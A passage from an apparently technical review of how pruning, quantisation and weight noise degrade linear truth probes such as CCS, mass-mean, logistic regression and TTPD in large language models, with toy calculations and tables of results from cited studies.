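This is an improvement, but the labelled probe still does better in every row. Cluster normalisation also did not reduce sensitivity to wording. On a set of general claims, CCS scored about 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with a preamble about a careful Professor Smith, whichever normalisation Laurito and colleagues used. They also could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result on the three models they tried, and the other effects were often weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. How easily a probe picks up a distractor instead of truth evidently depends on the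 model.

The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about which member is true. If a model represents the right answer before it reaches the word "positive" or "negative", the clusters could form around that answer. The same ending would then be correct for every pair in a cluster, so normalisation would subtract the truth signal.

None of these experiments altered a model's weights, so they are relevant to pruning or quantisation only if those changes can make truth less prominent than some other feature.

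### When truth loses first place

Some methods, like the principal-component relative of CCS, select the direction along which pair differences vary most. If the differences have variance 4 along the truth direction, variance 3 along an unrelated distractor at right angles to it, and less in every other direction, such a method selects the truth direction. If a perturbation then cuts the variance along the truth direction to 2 without changing the variance along the distractor, the method selects the distractor when refitted on the altered model, and its accuracy drops to chance.

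Most of the truth signal remains. Its size is the square root of its variance, so it has shrunk from 2 to 1.41. To see the effect on accuracy, suppose the truth signal is initially exactly $+2$ or $-2$ in each pair, depending on the answer, and add noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The noise raises all the variances equally, so their order doesn't change. The accuracy of a supervised probe that uses the truth direction then falls from $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$ to $\Phi(1.41) = 92.1\%$. The unsupervised method's old direction does exactly as well if it is frozen, and accuracy drops drastically only when the direction is refitted without labels.

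The collapse is also sudden. The method keeps the right direction as the truth variance falls from 4 towards 3, but loses it just below 3. Averaging accuracy over many datasets, each with its own distractor, would smooth out these jumps, so a gradual decline in average accuracy does not rule out switching.

CCS resembles this method in some respects. In Burns and colleagues' original tests, CCS averaged 71.2% and the leading component of the pair differences averaged 70.1%. To find out why, Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS on Llama-2-7B with one half of its loss removed. On statements about cities, the full loss gave 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 98%, and the consistency term alone, which encodes the logic of negation, gave only 70%. The confidence term therefore mattered much more. It rewards scores far from zero, which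 for a $\theta$ of fixed length are easiest to obtain where the activations vary most, so it pulls CCS towards high-variance directions.

Yet CCS can find truth even when it is not the leading component. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop, the leading component of the city differences scored 51%, the second component 97%, and CCS 98%. For numerical comparisons, truth appeared only in the fourth component, and CCS still reached 92%.

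The kind of distractor can explain this. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the scores of the two members of a pair along some direction. The consistency term is smallest when their sum is zero. More than one kind of distractor can give the difference $s^+ - s^-$ a variance of 3.

| Feature | Variance of $s^+ - s^-$ | Variance of $s^+ + s^-$ |
|---|---|---|
| Truth before the perturbation | 4 | 0 |
| Truth after it | 2 | 0 |
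| Distractor with opposite values in each pair | 3 | 0 |
| Distractor that varies independently in the two members | 3 | 3 |

The leading-component method uses only the property in the middle column, so it tracks either distractor instead of truth. CCS could keep tracking truth when the distractor is the one in the last row, because its consistency term penalises that distractor. The term doesn't penalise the distractor with opposite values. In that case, the pull towards high variance and the random starting values determine which feature CCS tracks, which fits the split between CCS probes in the Banana experiment.

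Such distractors also occur naturally. COPA is a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on it over 30 random starts, with a best run of 68%. Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS with an eigenvalue calculation that has no random start and returns a ranked list of contrasting directions. The top direction on COPA tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time. The same calculation would be a useful check on a perturbed model. If refitted CCS fails but a direction further down the list still separates true from false, the model still represents truth, but less prominently than some other contrast.

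### Noise in quiet directions

Labels protect a probe from being captured in this way, but supervised probes can still differ from one another. Suppose that the true and false centres are $\delta = (2, 1)$ apart, and that within each class the two coordinates vary independently with variances 4 and 0.04. The gap along the second coordinate is the smaller one, but statements hardly vary along it, so it is by far the better guide to truth. For a probe direction $\theta$ with its threshold midway between the centres,

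$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\delta}{2\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

The mass-mean probe uses $\theta = (2, 1)$. Half the gap between the projected centres is $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$, and the spread is $\sqrt{4\cdot4 + 1\cdot0.04} = 4.0$, so the probe's accuracy is $\Phi(0.62)$, or 73%.

The covariance-aware probe divides each coordinate of $\delta$ by its variance, so $\theta = (2/4,\ 1/0.04) = (0.5, 25)$. Half the gap is now $(1+25)/2 = 13$ and the spread is $\sqrt{0.25\cdot4 + 625\cdot0.04} = 5.1$. The accuracy is therefore $\Phi(13/5.1) = \Phi(2.55)$, or 99.5%.

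A perturbation then adds independent noise of variance 1 to each coordinate, without moving the centres. The first variance rises by a quarter, from 4 to 5, while the second becomes 26 times as large, going from 0.04 to 1.04.

| Probe | $\theta$ | Half the gap | Spread after noise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, frozen or refitted | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 73% | 71% |
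| Covariance-aware, frozen | (0.5, 25) | 13 | 25.5 | 99.5% | 69% |
| Covariance-aware, refitted | (0.4, 0.96) | 0.88 | 1.33 | 99.5% | 75% |

The frozen covariance-aware probe still puts fifty times as much weight on the second coordinate, though this weighting is no longer justified. It ends up slightly worse than the mass-mean probe, while the refitted version is better than both. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the protocol, and it can also depend on the measure. Above-chance retention is 0.89 for mass-mean, 0.39 for the frozen covariance-aware probe and 0.50 for the refitted one. By retention alone, mass-mean would rank as the more robust method under both protocols, even though the covariance-aware probe is the better choice when refitting is possible.

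The example assumes the noise is equally strong in every direction. If all the new noise fell on the first coordinate, the frozen covariance-aware probe would keep 99.4%. An experimenter can check which case is closer to real pruning or quantisation by comparing the spread along $\theta$ before and after the perturbation.

The covariance-aware probe stands in for logistic regression with a weak penalty, consistent with Marks and Tegmark's proof. A stronger penalty brings the probe's direction closer to the mass-mean direction and should make a frozen probe less fragile here.

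TTPD could fall on either side because its variants fit the truth direction differently, although the previous section treated them as sharing one. Bürger and colleagues regress the activations on the labels, which amounts to taking differences of means. The algorithm given by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead regresses the labels $y$ on the centred activations $\bar X$, as $(\bar X^\top \bar X)^{-1}\bar X^\top y$. With balanced classes, this gives the covariance-aware direction, so the two versions could respond quite differently to the same noise.

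### Could modelling polarity protect TTPD?

TTPD excludes the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ from its truth direction, but a mass-mean probe also does this on balanced data. With balanced data, any advantage that Bürger and colleagues' version of TTPD has over mass-mean must therefore come from the threshold.

TTPD's threshold shifts with polarity, and a toy model shows why this could matter more after damage. Suppose that along the truth direction, affirmative statements centre on $+1$ and negated ones on $-1$. Truth adds 2, falsehood subtracts 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With a single threshold at zero, true affirmative statements centre on 3, well above the threshold, but false ones centre on $-1$, and noise pushes 16% of them above zero. Similarly, 16% of true negated statements fall below zero. A threshold that moves with polarity avoids this problem.

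| Truth signal | Single threshold | Threshold that shifts with polarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (before) | 92% | 98% |
| 1 (after) | 74% | 84% |

Halving the truth signal puts false affirmative and true negated statements exactly on the single threshold, where the probe classifies them at chance. The benefit of the shifting threshold grows from about 6 points to 10.

This is still a hypothesis. In their pruning study, Fu and colleagues call TTPD the most robust of the four methods, citing the small standard deviations of its accuracy. But those deviations measure how much accuracy varies between runs with different training samples, not how much pruning lowers it. They also did not test TTPD without the polarity step. A more mundane explanation is that TTPD has little room to overfit a noisy model, because it averages many activations to get its truth direction and fits only three numbers in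 its last stage.

Modelling polarity could even hurt a frozen probe, because the shift in its threshold depends on a polarity direction learned from the original model. If that direction drifts, the shift will be wrong. In a summary of their work, Bürger and colleagues list robust estimation of polarity from the activations among the improvements TTPD still needs.

### What each account predicts

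| Method | Refitted on the altered model | Frozen | Evidence against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Drops abruptly, with large differences between random starts, while labelled probes still work | Declines about as gently as a supervised probe | All random starts decline together, and no lower-ranked direction separates true from false |
| Logistic regression, weak penalty | Recovers part of its loss | Loses heavily if noise enters quiet directions | The strength of the penalty makes no difference to the frozen probe |
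| Mass-mean | Scores about the same as when frozen | Loses little, from a lower start | Refitting helps a lot, which would mean that the class centres moved |
| TTPD | Beats mass-mean on mixed affirmative and negated statements | Depends on whether the polarity direction stays put | The advantage remains after the experimenter centres each test set on its own mean |

The test for TTPD is easy to run, because centring affirmative and negated statements separately gives mass-mean the same benefit as a threshold that shifts with polarity. Testing the CCS prediction takes more data. The experiment needs several levels of damage to distinguish a sudden switch from a steady decline, and it should keep the results from every random start, not only the run with the lowest loss, to show how the starts differ.

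## What happens when half of the weights are removed?

Fu and colleagues appear to have published the only study that fits all four methods to the same pruned models. Removing half of the weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the accuracy of every method, by amounts ranging from under 8 points for TTPD to 27 points for CCS.

Fu and colleagues used statements from Bürger and colleagues that cover six topics: city locations, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries and miscellaneous scientific facts. Each topic has an affirmative and a negated version, which makes twelve datasets with about 6,300 statements. Fu and colleagues refitted every probe on the pruned model, holding out one topic at a time, and read the layer 12 activations at the end of each statement. They took equally many statements from each dataset, and the smallest has only 164,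 so no training set exceeds 1,900 statements, which is fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the activations.

### Which weights Wanda deletes

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose an output is the weighted sum of two inputs. The first has a weight of 2 and a typical strength of 1, so its score is 2. The second has a weight of 0.5 and a typical strength of 10, so its score is 5. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight because it is smaller, while Wanda would remove the first because it contributes less to the output. The difference matters in large language models because a few activation dimensions are about 100 times larger than the rest, and models depend heavily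 on them.

Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output. At 50% sparsity, an output with 4,096 inputs loses the 2,048 weights with the lowest scores. Wanda does this for every output in every linear layer, and these layers hold about 99% of the model's weights. It estimates the typical strength of each input by running the model once on 128 passages of ordinary web text. The score doesn't measure whether a weight helps the model separate true statements from false ones, so Wanda will remove such a weight if its input is usually weak.

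### The four methods after pruning

These are the average accuracies over the twelve datasets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ± figures are standard deviations, presumably across training runs on different random samples, as in the protocol Fu and colleagues followed.

| Method | Before | After | Points lost | Above-chance retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 82.2% ± 7.7 | 55.2% ± 2.4 | 27.0 | 16% |
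| Mass-mean | 90.2% ± 0.5 | 74.9% ± 1.8 | 15.3 | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 90.1% ± 1.3 | 77.8% ± 2.5 | 12.2 | 69% |
| TTPD | 93.2% ± 0.4 | 85.6% ± 0.6 | 7.6 | 82% |

Mass-mean and logistic regression start at the same level, and logistic regression ends 3 points ahead, which is only slightly more than the variation between runs. TTPD leads both by much more than this variation.

CCS is harder to judge because its accuracy starts about 8 to 11 points below the others, and a weak probe might have less margin to lose. The idealised model from the first section, with two round clouds of activations, gives a rough test. In that model, logistic regression's fall from 90% to 78% means that the gap between the clouds shrank by 40% relative to their spread. The same shrinkage would have taken CCS from 82% to 71%, but it fell to 55%. CCS also ended up 8 points below the predicted accuracy on Llama-2-13B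 and 10 points below it on Mistral-7B, the other two models in the study. The calculation is crude because it treats an average over many datasets and runs as a single pair of clouds, but a weak start probably doesn't explain the collapse. Logistic regression still found a usable truth signal in the same model, so much of the loss must come from how CCS fits its direction.

Even 16% may be too high. Burns and colleagues scored each CCS probe with both possible assignments of true and false, then kept the higher accuracy. If Fu and colleagues did the same, an uninformative probe would average about 52% on datasets of these sizes, and CCS kept only about a tenth of its original accuracy above that baseline.

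### Do other models show the same order?

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. This table shows accuracy after pruning, with above-chance retention in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 55.2% (16%) | 66.6% (51%) | 61.5% (39%) |
| Mass-mean | 74.9% (62%) | 79.9% (80%) | 83.2% (82%) |
| Logistic regression | 77.8% (69%) | 87.2% (84%) | 84.6% (81%) |
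| TTPD | 85.6% (82%) | 87.6% (86%) | 87.1% (86%) |

The methods rank in the same order by accuracy on all three models, although mass-mean is slightly ahead of logistic regression on Mistral-7B by retention. The supervised methods differ much less on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B than on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-2-13B, TTPD leads logistic regression by half a point, which is well within the variation between runs, and TTPD was slightly behind before pruning. On all three models, CCS loses far more accuracy than any supervised method.

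Llama-3.1-8B also lost the most general performance. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, rose by 45%, compared with 23% for Llama-2-13B and 25% for Mistral-7B. Pruning lowered its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, from 82.5% to 60.5%. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions, fell from 60% to 55%. *UniComp* (2026), a study of 17 combinations of compression method and model, likewise found that the truthfulness of a compressed model's output correlates strongly with how much general performance the model retains.

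The probes may therefore do worse partly because pruning has removed some of the model's knowledge. If the pruned model no longer stores which country Bhopal is in, no probe can recover the answer. Testing probes only on facts that the pruned model can still produce when asked would help separate this loss of knowledge from damage to the truth representation.

### What the averages hide

Before pruning, every supervised probe scored about 92% or more on both the affirmative and the negated versions of statements about cities. After pruning, their accuracy differed greatly between the two versions.

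| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, affirmative | Llama-3.1-8B, negated | Llama-2-13B, affirmative | Llama-2-13B, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 58% | 61% | 70% | 76% |
| Mass-mean | 76% | 95% | 58% | 97% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 72% | 84% | 97% |
| TTPD | 91% | 81% | 72% | 98% |

On Llama-2-13B, the mass-mean probe classified 97% of the negated statements correctly but only 58% of the affirmative ones, fewer than CCS did. Lost knowledge can't explain this gap, because both versions concern the same cities, and the probe could not separate true negations from false ones unless the model still stored where most of those cities are. More likely, the threshold or the direction learned from the other five topics no longer suited affirmative statements about cities. Fu and colleagues report their probes' accuracy, which can't distinguish these two faults. AUC could, because a misplaced threshold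 doesn't affect it. If misplaced thresholds caused much of the loss, the retention figures understate how much of the truth signal survives pruning.

The choice of topics also affects the ranking, and with only six topics, a different selection could easily reorder the supervised methods. Fu and colleagues give separate scores for five of the twelve datasets. For the pruned Llama-3.1-8B, mass-mean averages 77% on those five and logistic regression averages 73%, which reverses their overall order. For Llama-2-13B, logistic regression beats TTPD on the same five, 84% to 79%.

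### Why a small spread is not robustness

Variation between runs is a poor criterion for robustness, though Fu and colleagues cite it in calling TTPD the most robust method. On Llama-3.1-8B, pruning reduced the standard deviation of CCS from 7.7 points to 2.4, slightly below the 2.5 of logistic regression, even though CCS was barely better than guessing and logistic regression classified 78% of statements correctly.

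The spread shrinks because accuracy has little room to vary once nearly every run is close to chance. The three pruned models fit this explanation.

| Pruned model | CCS accuracy above 50% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 11.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 16.6 points | 8.0 points |

On Llama-2-13B, where CCS kept half of its above-chance accuracy, its spread did not shrink. Pruning increased the spread of the supervised probes on every model. TTPD is the most robust method, but the better evidence for this is its retention, which is the highest on all three models.

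### How separability changes from layer to layer

To find out where in the model the truth signal weakens, Fu and colleagues used a measure of separability from Bürger and colleagues. For each dimension $k$ of a layer's activations, it divides the variance between the true and false classes by the variance within them, and then averages over all $d$ dimensions:

$$\text{sep}_l = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{V^{\text{between}}_k}{V^{\text{within}}_k}.$$

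If half of the statements are true, the between-class variance is the square of half the gap between the two class means. For example, if the gap is 2 and the within-class variance is 4, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is 0.25.

Separability peaked between layers 10 and 15 in the original Llama-3.1-8B and stayed highest there at every level of pruning. It fell as sparsity increased, but it changed little from 20% to 50% sparsity and declined seriously at 65%. Probe accuracy on a model pruned with TPLO, one of the remedies described below, also peaked around layer 12. The losses are therefore unlikely to come from probing the wrong layer.

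The accuracy of logistic regression follows a different pattern. Fu and colleagues refitted it at several levels of Wanda pruning on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Sparsity | Perplexity | Cities | Negated cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3 | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| 40% | 10.1 | 90.1% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 12.0 | 89.7% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 12.6 | 85.4% | 68.8% |
| 65% | 14.2 | 81.5% | 63.2% |

On negated cities, 26 of the 36 points lost at 65% sparsity were already lost at 40%, where separability still looked good. One possible reason is that the separability measure treats each dimension separately, while logistic regression can use correlations between dimensions to cancel noise. This is how it reached 77% in the two-dimensional example from the section on fitting methods. If pruning removed the correlation in that example but left each dimension's variance the same, separability would not change, but logistic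 regression would fall to 67%.

The sweep covers only logistic regression, so it cannot test the prediction that CCS fails suddenly.

### Pruning around the truth signal

Wanda removes the same share of weights from every layer. Fu and colleagues first tried to protect the truth signal by pruning the most separable layers less. Their method, Separability Weighted Layer-wise sparsity (SWL), sets each layer's sparsity in proportion to $1-\text{sep}_l$, within a narrow band around 50%. On all three models, all four probes were less accurate with SWL than with plain Wanda.

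Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to outliers, which are weights whose importance scores are several times the average for their layer. SWL prunes the early layers hardest and so deletes many important weights. SWL may also fail because the activation at layer 12 is the sum of the updates from every layer up to that point. Separability is low in the early layers because the model computes a statement's truth value later, but that computation depends on the early layers' output. The weights that SWL saves in layers after the twelfth cannot help a probe at layer 12, because nothing computed in those layers reaches it.

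OWL, an existing pruning method, instead keeps more weights in layers with more outliers. Fu and colleagues combined OWL with SWL in Truthful Pruning aligned by Layer-wise Outliers (TPLO). TPLO starts from SWL's allocation, substitutes OWL's for the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and shifts every layer's sparsity by the same amount so that the average is again 50%. The accuracies below are for Llama-3.1-8B with the standard web text as calibration data.

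| Method | Wanda | SWL | OWL | TPLO | Share of Wanda's loss that TPLO recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 55.2% | 54.9% | 57.3% | 60.2% | 19% |
| Mass-mean | 74.9% | 74.2% | 78.0% | 79.3% | 28% |
| Logistic regression | 77.8% | 77.5% | 79.9% | 80.8% | 25% |
| TTPD | 85.6% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 31% |

These gains did not reduce general language ability, since perplexity was 11.9 with TPLO and 12.0 with Wanda. But OWL alone accounts for most of the gain in the supervised probes, and nearly all of it for TTPD. That makes sense for a probe at layer 12, because most of the layers that affect it get OWL's allocation. TPLO helped CCS more than OWL did on Llama-3.1-8B, but the difference was only 1.2 points on Mistral-7B and 0.2 on Llama-2-13B. Under every pruning method, the best CCS average on Llama-3.1-8B was far below the worst result for any supervised probe.

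TPLO also needs true/false labels to compute separability. Someone using CCS because they have no labels would have to borrow some from easier statements.

Fu and colleagues also changed the calibration text, replacing half of the web passages with TruthfulQA questions and answers that GPT-4o had expanded into longer explanations. With Wanda on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised logistic regression by 0.5 points and TTPD by 0.1, but lowered mass-mean by 0.6 and CCS by 0.9. Calibrating on text about truth and misconceptions evidently isn't enough to give higher importance scores to the weights that these probes depend on.

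A developer who cared only about the probe could leave the layer it reads and all earlier layers unchanged. The probe's accuracy would then stay exactly the same, even without refitting. In a 32-layer model with a probe at layer 12, counting from zero, this protects 13 layers. Removing half of the model's weights would then require removing 84% of the weights in the other 19 layers, which would probably ruin the model's output.

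### Frozen probes, whole layers and larger models

All of these results are for probes refitted after pruning, so they don't show how a probe fitted before pruning would perform afterwards. A frozen CCS probe might do much better than the refitted one, or pruning might move the truth direction and harm all frozen probes. Duan's benchmark of frozen monitors covers twelve kinds of model update, but not pruning. Shire and Kim mention an unpublished study of a frozen probe for harmful requests under 2:4 pruning, which deletes two of every four neighbouring weights. According to their summary, the probe flagged fewer inputs at its old threshold after pruning.

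Indirect evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of learned features. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili took autoencoders trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and applied them to versions that Wanda had pruned to 50% sparsity. These autoencoders worked only slightly worse than ones trained on the pruned models. This suggests that pruning leaves the main structure of the activations intact, which would favour frozen probes.

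Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that an autoencoder can still reconstruct a model's activations well after pruning has made the model useless. Pruning Gemma 3 1B to 50% sparsity with Wanda raised its perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, but the share of activation variance that the old autoencoder failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Good reconstruction mainly depends on the high-variance directions surviving, and the truth direction need not be one of them.

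The study by Fu and colleagues also covers only unstructured pruning, which deletes the lowest-scoring individual weights wherever they are. Ordinary hardware gains little speed from such irregular gaps, so developers may prefer to remove regular blocks or whole components. Sun and colleagues found that regular patterns do more damage at the same sparsity. On Llama-2-13B, Wanda lowered average accuracy on seven general tasks from 63.0% to 60.8% with unstructured pruning, but to 55.0% with the 2:4 pattern. Regular patterns might also degrade truth probes more.

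Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, instead removed whole attention layers, the parts of the model that move information between token positions. They removed up to 16 from each of five models. Accuracy often held up, but other properties got worse, including how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. The study did not test truth probes. Its method mostly removes later layers, and a probe at layer 12 would be unaffected by removals after that layer. The probe could then keep its full accuracy while the model's output became less reliable.

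Pruning may harm larger models less. Sun and colleagues found that 50% unstructured pruning lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on their seven tasks by 3.5 points but left Llama-2-70B's almost unchanged, at 67.0% compared with 67.1% before pruning. Fu and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and size does not explain the differences among their three models. Mistral-7B is the smallest, yet its supervised probes kept about as much of their above-chance accuracy as those on Llama-2-13B, and more than those on Llama-3.1-8B.

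## Do quantisation and random noise do similar damage?

Quantising Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits barely changed the accuracy of refitted logistic regression probes, but removing half of the model's weights lowered it by 12 points. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of truth probes on a model with random noise added to its weights or activations. The closest experiments tested other kinds of probe or the model's own answers, and they suggest that the damage depends on the pattern of the perturbation as well as its size.

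### The model's answers at 4 and 2 bits

Most on-device deployments use 4-bit models, according to *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026). *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu et al., August 2025) tested ready-made quantised versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including versions made with two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that receive strong inputs, which reduces their relative error.

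The 2-bit models use AQLM, which replaces each group of eight weights with a pattern from a learned codebook. In the 1x16 variant, a 16-bit code selects one of 65,536 stored patterns. The 2x8 variant has far fewer stored patterns. It uses two 8-bit codes, each selecting from a list of 256, and replaces the group with the sum of the two selected patterns. Some versions add PV tuning, which trains the compressed model further.

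Each model had to label statements "True" or "False". These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last two columns are for pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or".

| Version | Bits | Affirmative | Negated | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 55.9% |
| AWQ | 4 | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| GPTQ | 4 | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 59.4% |
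| AQLM-PV 1x16 | 2 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 48.8% |
| AQLM-PV 2x8 | 2 | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 63.5% |

At 4 bits, the model lost at most about 2 points on simple statements. The "or" column provides little evidence about the effect of quantisation, because the original model was already close to guessing there.

Fu and colleagues write that the 1x16 variant fails at 2 bits and that 2x8 mitigates the loss, but their table shows the opposite. The table is probably right, because the 2x8 variant also did worse on TruthfulQA, and the only other 2x8 model in the study, a Mistral-7B, fell to 53% on negated statements. On Llama-3.1-70B, the drop with 1x16 was less than 2.5 points on both affirmative and negated statements.

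The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Even 4-bit quantisation sometimes did visible harm. AWQ lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on "and" statements from 92% to 74%, whereas accuracy was 93% with GPTQ. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that 4-bit quantisation made models, especially small ones, invent software package names much more often. General quality scores may not reveal such problems. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found, across 51 combinations of model and quantisation, that retained quality did not reliably indicate retained safety.

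### What a probe finds after 4-bit quantisation

Fu and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and of its AWQ-quantised version, holding out one topic at a time. Accuracy followed nearly the same curve in both models, rising steeply towards the middle layers and then levelling off near 100%.

This held under one prompt that asked for the truth and three that told the model to lie. The lying prompts often reversed the model's answers at 16 bits as well as at 4 and 2, so quantisation didn't create this weakness.

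The probes read the last token before the model's answer, where the activations may already encode whether that answer will be "True" or "False". A probe could therefore score highly by detecting the upcoming answer, even if the model always lied, because logistic regression would learn from the labels that an upcoming "False" means the statement is true. This explanation works less well for prompts under which the model lied only some of the time. Fitting the probe under an honest prompt and applying it unchanged under a lying one would test the explanation directly. A probe that had learned to detect the upcoming answer would get most statements wrong under the lying prompt.

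The signal could also weaken modestly while accuracy stays near 100%. True and false statements were better separated in the original model than in its quantised versions, according to the separability measure from the pruning section.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) gives further evidence of a strong signal at 4 bits. Linear probes fitted to 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA and 0.92 to 0.96 on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia. These scores are for the best layer in each case, so they are slightly optimistic. Aiersilan did not probe the 16-bit models, so the results can't show how much quantisation weakened the signal.

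Neither study provides enough evidence to rank the four methods. Fu and colleagues did not test CCS, mass-mean or TTPD on quantised models, and the pruning results showed that a good result for logistic regression does not guarantee one for CCS. Fu and colleagues also fitted no probes at 2 bits, where the model's answers deteriorated most. The evidence on frozen probes comes from safety monitors. Both Duan and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that quantisation disturbs these monitors much less than fine-tuning does.

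### Why 4 bits may spare what pruning damages

Whether quantisation and random noise do similar damage probably depends partly on the size of the error each adds to the weights. The following values assume that a model's weights follow a bell curve, and they give the typical error (its root mean square) as a fraction of the typical weight. They come from standard formulas, not from measurements on a real model.

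| Change to the weights | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Round to the best sixteen levels (4 bits) | 0.10 |
| Delete the smallest half | 0.27 |
| Round to the best four levels (2 bits) | 0.34 |

Deleting the smallest half of the weights therefore produces an error 2.7 times as large as that of good 4-bit rounding. Methods that encode weights in groups, such as AQLM, can achieve a smaller error than the one in the last row. But for independent, normally distributed weights, no 2-bit code can have an error below 0.25, which is close to the figure for pruning. If the damage to truth probes depends only on the size of the error, the probes should degrade about as much at 2 bits as at 50% sparsity. Fu and colleagues could test this by fitting the same probes to the AQLM models they already have.

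The comparison is rough because practical methods don't treat all weights alike. If all inputs are equally strong, Wanda deletes the smallest half of each output's weights. Otherwise, it allows a larger error in the weights to reduce the error in the output. AWQ and GPTQ are also designed to limit output error.

Some evidence suggests that 4-bit quantisation also has little effect on this model's other representations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how far apart Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations were for safety concepts such as harmful and harmless content. The separation changed by at most 4.4% across 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

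Easy test statements may make 4-bit quantisation look safer than it is. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, gave four models the same trivia questions before and after quantisation. After 4-bit quantisation, models failed 43–51% of the questions that only they had originally answered correctly, but only 6–19% of those that all four had. They quantised activations, whereas Fu and colleagues quantised weights. If the pattern carries over, testing a probe on chemical symbols and the home countries of famous inventors would miss much of the damage.

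### Is rounding error just noise?

Sathyanarayanan and Xu also compared quantisation directly with random noise. In one experiment, they rounded the activations at a single layer to 3 bits, then replaced the rounding error with Gaussian noise of the same size. They measured whether the model could still continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

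| Change to the activations | Share of copying accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| 3-bit rounding | 0.1% |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | 68% |
| The rounding error with random signs | 70% |
| 3-bit rounding after rotation | 98% |

Rounding does so much more harm because a few activations are far larger than the rest. The largest one sets the step between levels, so most of the others are smaller than half a step and all become zero, whereas noise blurs them. The experimenter can rotate the activations before rounding, which spreads the large values across coordinates, and reverse the rotation afterwards. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu applied 4-bit rounding with rotation throughout a model, the error behaved much more like noise on the copying task.

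For stored facts, though, noise did more damage than quantisation. Llama-3.2-3B originally answered 777 of the trivia questions correctly. It got 227 of these wrong after 4-bit quantisation with rotation and 506 wrong after Gaussian noise of the same overall size was added instead, although the two versions had almost the same perplexity. With the sign of each rounding error randomised but its size unchanged, the model got 242 wrong. The signs therefore hardly mattered, and the difference came from how the error was spread across the activations.

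Truth probes could also be sensitive to which directions the noise reaches. In the calculated example from the section on why the methods might fail at different rates, noise ruined a frozen covariance-aware probe if it reached the directions in which activations vary little, but otherwise barely affected the probe.

These results come from quantising activations, which Fu and colleagues left at full precision. Activations can be more sensitive to quantisation than weights. When *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) rounded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states to 4 bits, some different prompts ended up with identical vectors in the deeper layers, so no probe on those vectors could tell the prompts apart.

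### Probes on noisy models

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment with noisy weights. They added Gaussian noise to every parameter of a partly trained OLMo3-7B, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 times the parameter's typical size. By the calculation above, noise at 0.1 is about as large as a 4-bit rounding error, and noise at 0.2 is smaller than the error from 50% pruning.

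Their probes predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, so they are not truth probes. Each probe is a small transformer that takes the model's activations for the question as input. The questions cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. Liu and colleagues trained the probes on four clean versions of the model from different points in its training, then applied them unchanged to the noisy versions.

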